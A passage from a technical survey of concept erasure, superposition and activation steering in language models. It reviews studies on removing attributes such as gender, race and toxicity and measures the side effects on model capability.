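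Another approach is to change the representation before erasing the attribute. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much of a probe's ability to predict the task disappears when LEACE erases the attribute. They then train a transformation that reduces this interference and apply an existing erasure method to the result. Accuracy on the combination of task and attribute with the lowest accuracy rose by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage, so much of the damage from the existing methods was avoidable.

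### How much information perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much of a representation x can survive in an edited version x′ that is completely independent of Z:

I(x′; x) ≤ H(x | Z)

The left side is the information x′ carries about x, and the right side is the uncertainty about x that remains once Z is known, both in bits. The bound holds because x′ is independent of Z, so I(x′; x) equals I(x′; x | Z), which cannot exceed H(x | Z).

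This limit concerns information about the representation as a whole, not about the task. It looks generous because an attribute with two values carries at most one bit, so a method that reaches the limit removes no more than one bit.

Suppose the tweets have only four possible representations, one for each cell of the first table. These contain 1.72 bits of information, of which perfect erasure can keep at most 0.72. The paper shows how to reach this limit when the distributions of the two groups are rearrangements of each other, as 80–20 and 20–80 are. Its method gives one output to the common case in each dialect (happy tweets in African American English and sad ones in Standard American English) and another output to the two rare cases. The output is independent of dialect and keeps all 0.72 bits. But half of the tweets given each output are happy, so the output contains no information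 about sentiment. Anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can combine it with the output to work out the dialect exactly.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* guarantees that perfect erasure can preserve everything else, but only if everything else is independent of the attribute. Its method trains one network to compress each representation and another to reconstruct the original from the compressed version and the attribute, while penalizing any dependence between those two inputs. Gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies, so the guarantee does not apply there. Even so, after erasure, classifiers could still predict occupation from BERT's representations with about 74% accuracy, but gender with only about 56%, close to guessing. At a similar level of erasure with Obliviator, occupation accuracy was about 56% when the method was not given occupation labels and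 61% when it was. Most of the loss from earlier nonlinear methods was therefore due to the methods rather than the correlation.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to particular definitions of removal, and the right definition depends on the purpose. If a hospital shares diagnoses anyway, hiding what a diagnosis reveals about treatment protects nobody, so it makes more sense to erase treatment information only among patients with the same diagnosis. But if hiring labels record past discrimination, some departures from them may be corrections, and Zhao and Gordon's bound still counts those as errors.

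The correlation may also change after deployment. If half of the tweets in each dialect are then happy, b is 0. The original score would average 0.5 in both dialects. The edited score from the earlier table would average −0.1 in African American English and 0.5 in Standard American English, so erasure would introduce a bias. Task-conditional erasure avoids this if the representations of happy tweets and of sad tweets do not change. Holstege and colleagues tested a related case by training on biographies with correlated labels and testing on uncorrelated ones. SPLINCE outperformed LEACE by a wider margin as the correlation in training grew stronger.

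The conflict between linear guardedness and the task signal also applies only to linear predictors. On the X-rays, a small neural network lost 0.021 after LEACE, compared with 0.176 for the linear probe. The version of the theorem that covers nonlinear predictors requires the representation to be completely independent of Z, which practical methods only approximate. How much a language model loses therefore depends partly on how its later layers use the edited representation.

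Erasing a concept can unavoidably disturb others even when no labels are correlated. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* derives a lower bound of κ(1 − ε)/L on the disturbance to other concepts. Here κ is the share of the target's region of activations that overlaps with other concepts, ε is the highest permitted probability that the target still appears, and L measures how sensitive the images are to changes in the activations. For the two targets compared earlier, the estimated overlap was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle".

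## How limited dimensions make unrelated features overlap

A network can represent two features in overlapping directions even if nothing in the data connects them. A space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to encode far more features than their representations have dimensions. Some of the features' directions must therefore overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to examine completely and showed how superposition arises in them.

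### Why a network lets features overlap

Each of these networks takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into fewer numbers, h, and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and a sparse feature is zero most of the time. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance, which stands for how much the feature helps with a task.

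Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important in separate dimensions and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

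The reason is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and their importances are 1 and I. The network can store only the first feature and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected error of I(p/3 − p²/4). It can instead store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the sign of h shows which, and ReLU recovers both values exactly. If both are active, they partly cancel, so the expected error is (1 + I)p²/6.

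| Probability of being active | Importance of the second feature | Error if the network ignores it | Error if the two overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.0078 | 0.0165 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

Overlap helps when features are rarely active at the same time. Overlapping an unimportant feature with an important one helps only if they are active together even more rarely, because the interference also damages the important one. In the trained networks, the transitions between ignoring a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension were abrupt.

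How often a feature occurs also affects how much room it gets. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them was active. The others moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out.

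### Overlap that comes from the data

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of packing incidental interference and distinguishes it from structural interference. Marine biology and abstract algebra, for example, may share dimensions just because they rarely come up together. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related, as with the days of the week, whose arrangement encodes their order.

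Correlated features don't always overlap. When two features always occurred together, the toy networks tended to put them at right angles, since any overlap would distort both. With less room, the networks gave the two features nearby directions, and with less still, they merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

In realistic data, overlap between correlated features can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81% of the passages containing it, the surrounding words improved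 the reconstruction. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. The clusters returned when the researchers penalised large weights, because shared directions need smaller weights than separate ones.

The side effects of deleting a direction therefore depend on why the features overlap. If the overlap is incidental, the deletion damages an unrelated feature. If it comes from correlation, the deletion also removes evidence that the network was using, such as what "December" implies about "Christmas".

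With more dimensions, the directions for the months in these networks moved closer to right angles, although the months still occurred together in the text. Adding dimensions can therefore reduce the capability lost by deleting a direction without reducing the capability lost by erasing the concept. In the earlier example of the 1,000 tweets, sentiment would still predict the dialect correctly 80% of the time, even if the two had perpendicular directions.

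### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of N directions in M dimensions. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Take N vectors of length 1 and add up the matrices vvᵀ. The result is an M × M matrix whose eigenvalues sum to N.
2. The squares of these eigenvalues add up to the total of all the squared cosines between the vectors, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. M numbers that sum to N have the smallest total of squares when they are all N/M, so this total is at least N²/M.
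3. Subtract N for the vectors' cosines with themselves, and divide by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs that remain. The average squared cosine is at least (N − M) / ((N − 1)M).

The largest cannot be below the average, so

largest |cosine| ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

The table applies the earlier projection formula, in which deleting a direction at cosine r leaves 1 − r² of the signal, to two cases.

| Features and dimensions | Minimum for the largest cosine | Length left | Signal at an unadapted reader |
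|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 4 | 0.43 | 90% | 82% |
| 10,000 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.95% | 99.9% |

These figures describe the pair of features that overlap most in the best possible arrangement. The figure for 12 features in 4 dimensions is slightly too optimistic because no arrangement can reach the bound. Fickus and Mixon explain that reaching it requires every pair to have the same absolute cosine, which is possible only if the number of features is at most M(M + 1)/2, where M is the number of dimensions. For 4 dimensions, that limit is 10. According to *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, the lowest achievable absolute cosine for the most overlapping pair among 12 features is 0.5, which would leave 75% of the signal.

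The number of dimensions affects the bound much more than the number of features does. However many features there are, the bound never exceeds 1/√M, which is 0.5 for 4 dimensions and 0.032 for 1,000. A wide network can therefore hold many features with little overlap between any two, if it spreads them out well.

### Why small overlaps can still matter

By the same proof, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to at least N/M − 1 on average. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 9. Adding an amount δ of one feature to the network's activations would then shift each other feature's reading by only about 0.03δ, but the squares of those shifts would add up to 9δ², compared with δ² for the intended change.

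Whether this does harm depends on how later layers process it. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can filter out small shifts. If it outputs zero for any input below 0.1, the shifts of 0.03 from an edit of strength 1 cause no side effects, but the shifts of 0.3 from an edit of strength 10 get through.

Overlaps also add up when many features are active. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.03 to the feature being read, they typically shift the reading by about 0.13 if their signs are random, but by 0.6 if the signs all agree. An attacker can choose an input that makes them agree. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

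Real features are also unlikely to be evenly spread, since they differ in frequency and importance and related ones cluster together. Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which the average overlap is a poor guide to individual overlaps. They place "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a triangle on a plane, and "heads" and "tails" in opposite directions along a third axis. The squared cosines total 8.5, barely above the minimum of 8.33 for five features in three dimensions. Yet deleting the "heads" direction also removes "tails" completely, while leaving the other three unchanged. A large model could likewise have a low average overlap even if one harmful feature overlaps almost completely with a useful one.

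### Whether more toxic data makes toxicity easier to suppress

If rare features get less room, removing most examples of a harmful behaviour from the training data could make the feature for that behaviour overlap more with other features. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, first in a toy network and then in language models.

The toy network was a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and had only four dimensions. It learned four distinct sequences from each of three sources, making 12 features. Li and colleagues varied how much data one source contributed and trained ten networks on each mixture. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature.

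Features from the rare source were the most entangled. As that source contributed more data, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. That average is far above the theoretical minimum, so training did not spread the features evenly. At a cosine of 0.8, deleting one feature leaves only 36% of its nearest neighbour's signal. However, the researchers took the directions from linear probes, and a probe's direction can differ from the direction the network uses to encode the feature.

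They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. All versions trained on the same amount of clean web text, to which the researchers added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. They trained two models at each of six proportions of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total.

To see how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. The probes classified 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, as toxic or not. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering changes only the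 best heads.

The added text did little measurable harm to general ability. The researchers compared models trained on equal amounts of text using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

| Share of 4chan text | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% |
| 15% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 31.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, so these models had little of the tested knowledge to lose. Average accuracy on eight easier benchmarks stayed at 51–52%.

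Finally, Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 heads while the models wrote. The prompts came from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100. The last column gives the models' prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. Each cell shows the clean model first and the model trained with 10% 4chan text second.

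| Intervention | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

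The model trained on data that included 4chan text was more toxic before steering but much easier to detoxify. On ToxiGen, it was less toxic after weak steering than the clean model was after strong steering, and its loss rose far less. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) at similar losses (2.85 and 2.88).

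Adding toxic data helped only up to a share of 10%, beyond which toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, showed a similar pattern, with ToxiGen toxicity of 38.9 in the clean model, 27.5 in the 10% model and 29.3 in the 20% model. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the added data made little difference (39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 at 10%).

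It is less clear that reduced entanglement explains the improvement. Li and colleagues did not measure the angles between features in OLMo, and higher probe accuracy shows only that toxicity is easier to read. Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. A less entangled direction should have led to a smaller increase, unless the same setting moved the 4chan model's activations further.

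The study covers one model size, one target and one extreme source of toxic text, so the 10% figure may not hold in other cases. Steering also leaves the toxic knowledge in the weights, so anyone who turns steering off gets the more toxic model. Filtering harmful data out of the training text avoids that risk.

### Training features to be more nearly orthogonal

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) took another approach in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reducing the overlap directly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 65,536 directions for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and the autoencoder used 20 at a time.

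1. Fine-tune the autoencoder to reconstruct activations while penalising overlap. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared dot products between pairs of directions, estimated at each step from 1,024 random directions.
2. Insert the autoencoder halfway through the language model, so that all information passes through it.
3. Hold the dictionary fixed and fine-tune the rest of the model around it on mathematical word problems.

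The penalty cannot remove all the overlap. By the calculation above, each direction's squared cosines with the others must still add up to at least 27 on average. But Miller and colleagues proved that this sum limits the side effects of an edit. In their simplified model, the average squared difference between the ideal output and the actual one is at most proportional to

(d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

d is the number of directions and μ is the average squared cosine between them, so (d − 1)μ is the sum just mentioned. K is the number of active features, σ² is their variance and δ is the size of the edit. Reducing the overlap lowers this limit in proportion, but the actual side effects may be well below it.

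To test edits, researchers found 12 features that correspond to men's first names and replaced one with another while the model solved word problems, for 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time with no penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The share of problems solved correctly after the swap did not change significantly, and neither did accuracy without any edits on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. In one case, the researchers replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still reached the right answer.

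There is weaker evidence that the edits left everything else unchanged. One measure of how much of the original wording survived rose only from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strictest one, and it fell with the two milder ones. The model with the strictest penalty also used about two thirds as many directions as the one without a penalty, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer features instead of better-separated ones.

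In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made name swaps more successful, and accuracy did not fall significantly. But Miller and colleagues fine-tuned every model on mathematics and then measured task performance only on mathematics. The penalty also discourages the helpful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found between related words, and any resulting damage might show up only on broader language tests. As Miller and colleagues point out, a character's name does not affect the arithmetic. These experiments therefore do not show whether a model could lose a feature that its reasoning depends on without losing other abilities.

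## Changing a model's activations and measuring the side effects

Steering changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. In a language model, researchers usually steer the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them, so a change at one layer affects all later layers.

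### How steering works

The most common method finds a direction from contrasting examples:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the target, such as the same job applications under men's and women's names.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the steering direction s.
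4. Change each activation h along s while the model runs.

Researchers mostly use one of three changes:

- Addition: h′ = h + αs
- Directional ablation: h′ = h − (h · s) s
- Affine editing: h′ = h − (h · s − m) s

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the text involves the target, and the user chooses the strength α. Directional ablation removes the whole component along s, using the same projection that hard debiasing applies to word embeddings, so it has no strength setting. Affine editing sets the component along s to a chosen value m, often the midpoint between the averages of the two sets.

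The midpoint matters when both sets lie far from zero. Suppose the component along s averages 8 for women's applications and 6 for men's. Ablation moves both averages to 0. This removes the difference, but it also removes a shared component of about 7 that later layers may rely on. Affine editing moves both averages to 7, so each changes by only 1.

Contrasting examples work only if someone has specified the target in advance. The sparse autoencoders described in the previous section find directions without labels. If x is an activation and v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary, then

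f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The numbers f give the activity of each feature, W, b and c are learned constants, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the total activity, which keeps most of the numbers in f at zero. Because of superposition, the dictionary needs many more directions than the activation has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many directions as dimensions, and ε still accounted for 1–15% of the variation. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

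One can steer a model with a feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every activation, or by changing the feature's activity f. Setting f to zero leaves the activations unchanged on text where the feature is inactive, whereas adding the direction changes them on all text.

### How the loss grows with strength

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that the benefit of adding a steering vector to a model's activations grows linearly with the vector's strength, while the damage grows quadratically. If so, the benefit of weak steering should outweigh the damage.

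A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. Suppose that steering with strength r raises the score of every acceptable answer, relative to every unacceptable one, by at least 2cr, where c is a constant. The odds of an acceptable answer then grow by a factor of at least e^(2cr). If B is the probability of an acceptable answer minus that of an unacceptable one, and B₀ is its value without steering, then

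B ≥ tanh(cr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that is almost straight in the middle, so B rises roughly linearly until it levels off.

For a question unrelated to the target, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering shifts the answers' scores at random. If a wrong answer gains 0.5 relative to the correct one, its weight is multiplied by 1.65, and if it loses 0.5, by 0.61. These average 1.13, so the wrong answers together gain weight. The linear parts of the two changes cancel, which leaves an increase proportional to r². If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, and k measures the size of the random shifts, then

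P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + k²r²/2)]

This leaves out two constants that loosen the bound. The table sets c and k to 0.5, which is within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated, and starts from B₀ = −0.5 and P₀ = 90%.

| Strength r | Lower bound on B | Upper bound on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 40% |

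Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, Meta's language model. They steered the base version away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of B in every case, with a modest loss of accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Scores on MMLU and on a programming test peaked near zero strength and fell roughly parabolically as the strength moved away from zero.

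The argument should fail when the task depends on the target, as when a model steered away from violence has to answer questions about a war. Steering would then tend to lower the correct answer's score across questions, so the linear parts would not cancel and the loss would be roughly linear from the start. This is why Wolf and colleagues assume random shifts only for unrelated questions. The gain also isn't guaranteed if the direction fails to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

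The second bound is also an upper limit on helpfulness, so it proves that strong steering must do damage but cannot show that weak steering is safe. The evidence that weak steering is safe comes from experiments.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) supports the general shape of the curve. The company added 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, MMLU accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. The researchers estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers per question, which made the curves noisy, so they could have missed small losses between −5 and 5.

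### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They gave each model the same résumés under names that suggested the candidate was Black or White and male or female, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination.

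In simple prompts, these instructions kept the bias below about 2%. It returned when the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the bias grew from 2% to 11%. Across all the models and settings, it reached as much as 12% and always favoured Black and female candidates. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not expose the bias, because the explanations never mentioned race or gender.

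The researchers then applied affine editing to four open-weight models. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find one direction for race and one for gender, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few highly variable ones would not dominate. They moved the activation at every layer and token to the midpoint along both directions. The remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

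| Model | MMLU, before → after | Applicants accepted with realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

This is good evidence that an association can be removed with little loss of capability. The edit also worked when the résumés omitted names but mentioned a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models again favoured the Black candidates, and the edit greatly reduced the gap. The researchers had derived the race direction from names and explicit labels, so it evidently captures something more general than those cues.

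The change in acceptance rates is less reassuring. Karvonen and Marks attribute it mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap only by accepting more of the disfavoured group would raise the average by 6 points, so closing two such gaps, one for race and one for gender, would add at most 12. The edit probably also made the model more likely to accept candidates in general. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

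Directional ablation worked on Mistral and Gemma 2 in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is because activations in Gemma 3 are unusually large. That fits the earlier example, in which setting a component to zero also removes a large part that both groups share.

### A classifier that learned gender along with profession

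Karvonen and Marks could give the same résumé a man's name or a woman's, so gender was independent of everything else in their data. Marks and colleagues tried a much harder case. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using the dataset of short biographies from earlier experiments, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman.

In such data, the gender and profession labels are identical. The correlation b from the section on erasure is 1, so an eraser fitted to these labels would delete profession along with gender, and no weighting of the examples could separate them. A classifier that relies entirely on gender also scores perfectly in training. The information needed to separate gender from profession has to come from outside this data, and in this experiment it came from people who read the features.

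1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.
2. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's answers, by multiplying the change in its activity if set to zero by the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to that activity. This picked out 67 features.
3. Look at the texts that activate each feature most and the tokens it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
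4. Set those 55 features to zero, and optionally retrain the classifier on the original data.

They called this method SHIFT and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this test set, a classifier that ignores gender should agree with the gender labels half the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
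|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier trained on data without the correlation. Retraining on the biased data did not restore the reliance on gender, because the gender features were still switched off. Removing individual neurons worked much worse, even when the researchers chose them using labels from the balanced data. The two signals were therefore much easier to separate as features than as neurons.

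*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three language models with a faster way to select features. Accuracy on profession was about the same as with SHIFT or slightly better, and agreement with gender stayed near 50%.

The test of capability was narrow, though. Even without gender, the text contains plenty of evidence for telling a professor from a nurse, such as the words "university" or "patients". Marks and colleagues tested only the classifier, so the result does not show whether Pythia could still, for example, choose the right pronoun with those 55 features switched off.

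### Effects on behaviour that nobody meant to change

Within the safe range of strengths, Anthropic found that steering often changed more than its target. Raising the strength of a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%.

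One reason is that people name a feature after the texts that activate it, and the name may not describe its effect on the output. Turning up a feature that is active when a text discusses gender bias does not necessarily reduce bias. Political opinions are also correlated in the training text, so the model may have learned the link between abortion and immigration from that text, rather than linking them by accident because it has limited room to represent them separately.

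Other features worked better. Turning up a feature for presenting multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test's questions. Turning up a neutrality feature also lowered bias in all nine categories, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description of the desired behaviour, generates contrasting examples, and chooses sparse-autoencoder features and their strengths. They used it to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as funny, concise and empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another language model rated the answers' coherence from 1 to 5 and how well they matched the style on a five-point scale.

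| Model and method | Style | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no style requested | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, style requested in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no style requested | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, style requested in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

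The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the style. In the smaller model, steering towards concise or diplomatic answers left accuracy at about 61%, but steering towards humour reduced it to 32% and steering towards an educational style to 25%. Answers to exam questions are already fairly diplomatic but almost never humorous, so steering towards diplomacy had less to change. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss more to the steering method than to the styles, because asking for the same styles in the prompt did not reduce accuracy.

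Some of the measured loss may come from missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it lacked the required tag, and incoherent answers often lacked it. They also tested only the steering strengths that Auto Steer chose, so weaker steering might have given a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects.

A test of knowledge can also miss side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered three models on refusal, bias and hallucination (making up facts), then measured many other behaviours. Reasoning held up well, and the largest side effects were on social behaviour and moral judgment. For instance, suppressing refusal made the models more sycophantic. Steering against bias changed how often two of the models hallucinated, and reducing one kind of bias sometimes increased another. The effects also differed between models, so results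 from one model don't reliably predict the effects on another.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things to test when steering a model: whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those behaviours still hold on unfamiliar inputs. MMLU covers only unrelated abilities. Wolf and colleagues' argument implies that weak steering should damage these abilities least.

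### Overlap between safety and language

If side effects come from shared directions, we should be able to predict them by measuring the overlap beforehand. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) tested this in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, using three models that answer questions in eight languages. They asked whether making a model safer would damage its ability to reply in the right language.

They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. For each language and layer, they selected five features whose activity best predicted a harmful answer, five that best predicted a harmless one and five that best identified the language. To measure overlap, they found each safety feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features and averaged the results. They then switched features off, or raised them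 by their highest observed activity, while the model wrote the first 100 tokens of its answer.

Of the large improvements, the one with the smallest side effects was for German questions in Llama. At layer 18, the overlap between the harmless features and the German features was only 0.093. Raising the harmless features cut harmful responses from 28.29% to 16.15%. The share of lines written in German fell by 5.7 percentage points, and 92% of the responses were fully fluent.

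Switching off harm features for Hindi gave larger reductions but did more damage where the overlap was high:

| Model and layer | Overlap with Hindi | Harmful responses, before → after | Fully fluent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 26 | 0.518 | 27.2% → 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen, layer 21 | 0.541 | 50.9% → 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, layer 39 | 0.041 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen also wrote substantially less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept answering in Hindi. But Gemma had much less harmful behaviour to remove and changed less, so its small side effects may partly reflect a weaker intervention.

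A comparison within Llama avoids that problem. Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the same harm features and tested the model on a different set of dangerous questions. Harmful responses fell by almost the same amount in all four languages.

| Language | Overlap | Fall in harmful responses | Fall in lines in the right language | Fully fluent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 7.1 points | 3.9 points | 92.6% |
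| Arabic | 0.325 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 6.8 points | 22.5 points | 80.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 6.9 points | 19.5 points | 80.0% |

The damage rises with overlap, except that the model lost slightly more of its ability in Chinese than in Vietnamese. Four languages are too few to establish a precise relationship, and they differ in other ways, such as how much of each was in the training data. Llama's greater ability in English is probably part of the reason English was damaged least.

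The researchers told the language models judging safety to count incoherent answers as safe, so some of the improvement in Hindi may come from answers that had become nonsense. This matters much less for German, where no response fell into the two lowest classes of fluency. The researchers also replaced each activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction. The Llama autoencoders captured only about 78% of the variation in activations, so the replacement itself may have done some of the damage, although the lost variation hardly affected the model's predictions on ordinary text.

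### Why the costs differ so much

| Study | Change | Where | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Race and gender moved to the midpoint | Every layer and token | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU |
| Marks and colleagues | 55 gender features set to zero | Selected features throughout a tiny model | None on profession after retraining |
| Anthropic | One feature added, strengths −20 to 20 | Residual stream, whole prompt and answer | Little on MMLU up to strength 5; side effects on other biases |
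| Sprejer and colleagues | Features for a style, strengths set automatically | Chosen by the tool | 13 to 20 points on MMLU compared with prompting |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Five safety features switched off or raised | One layer, first 100 tokens | From almost none to heavy loss of language and fluency |

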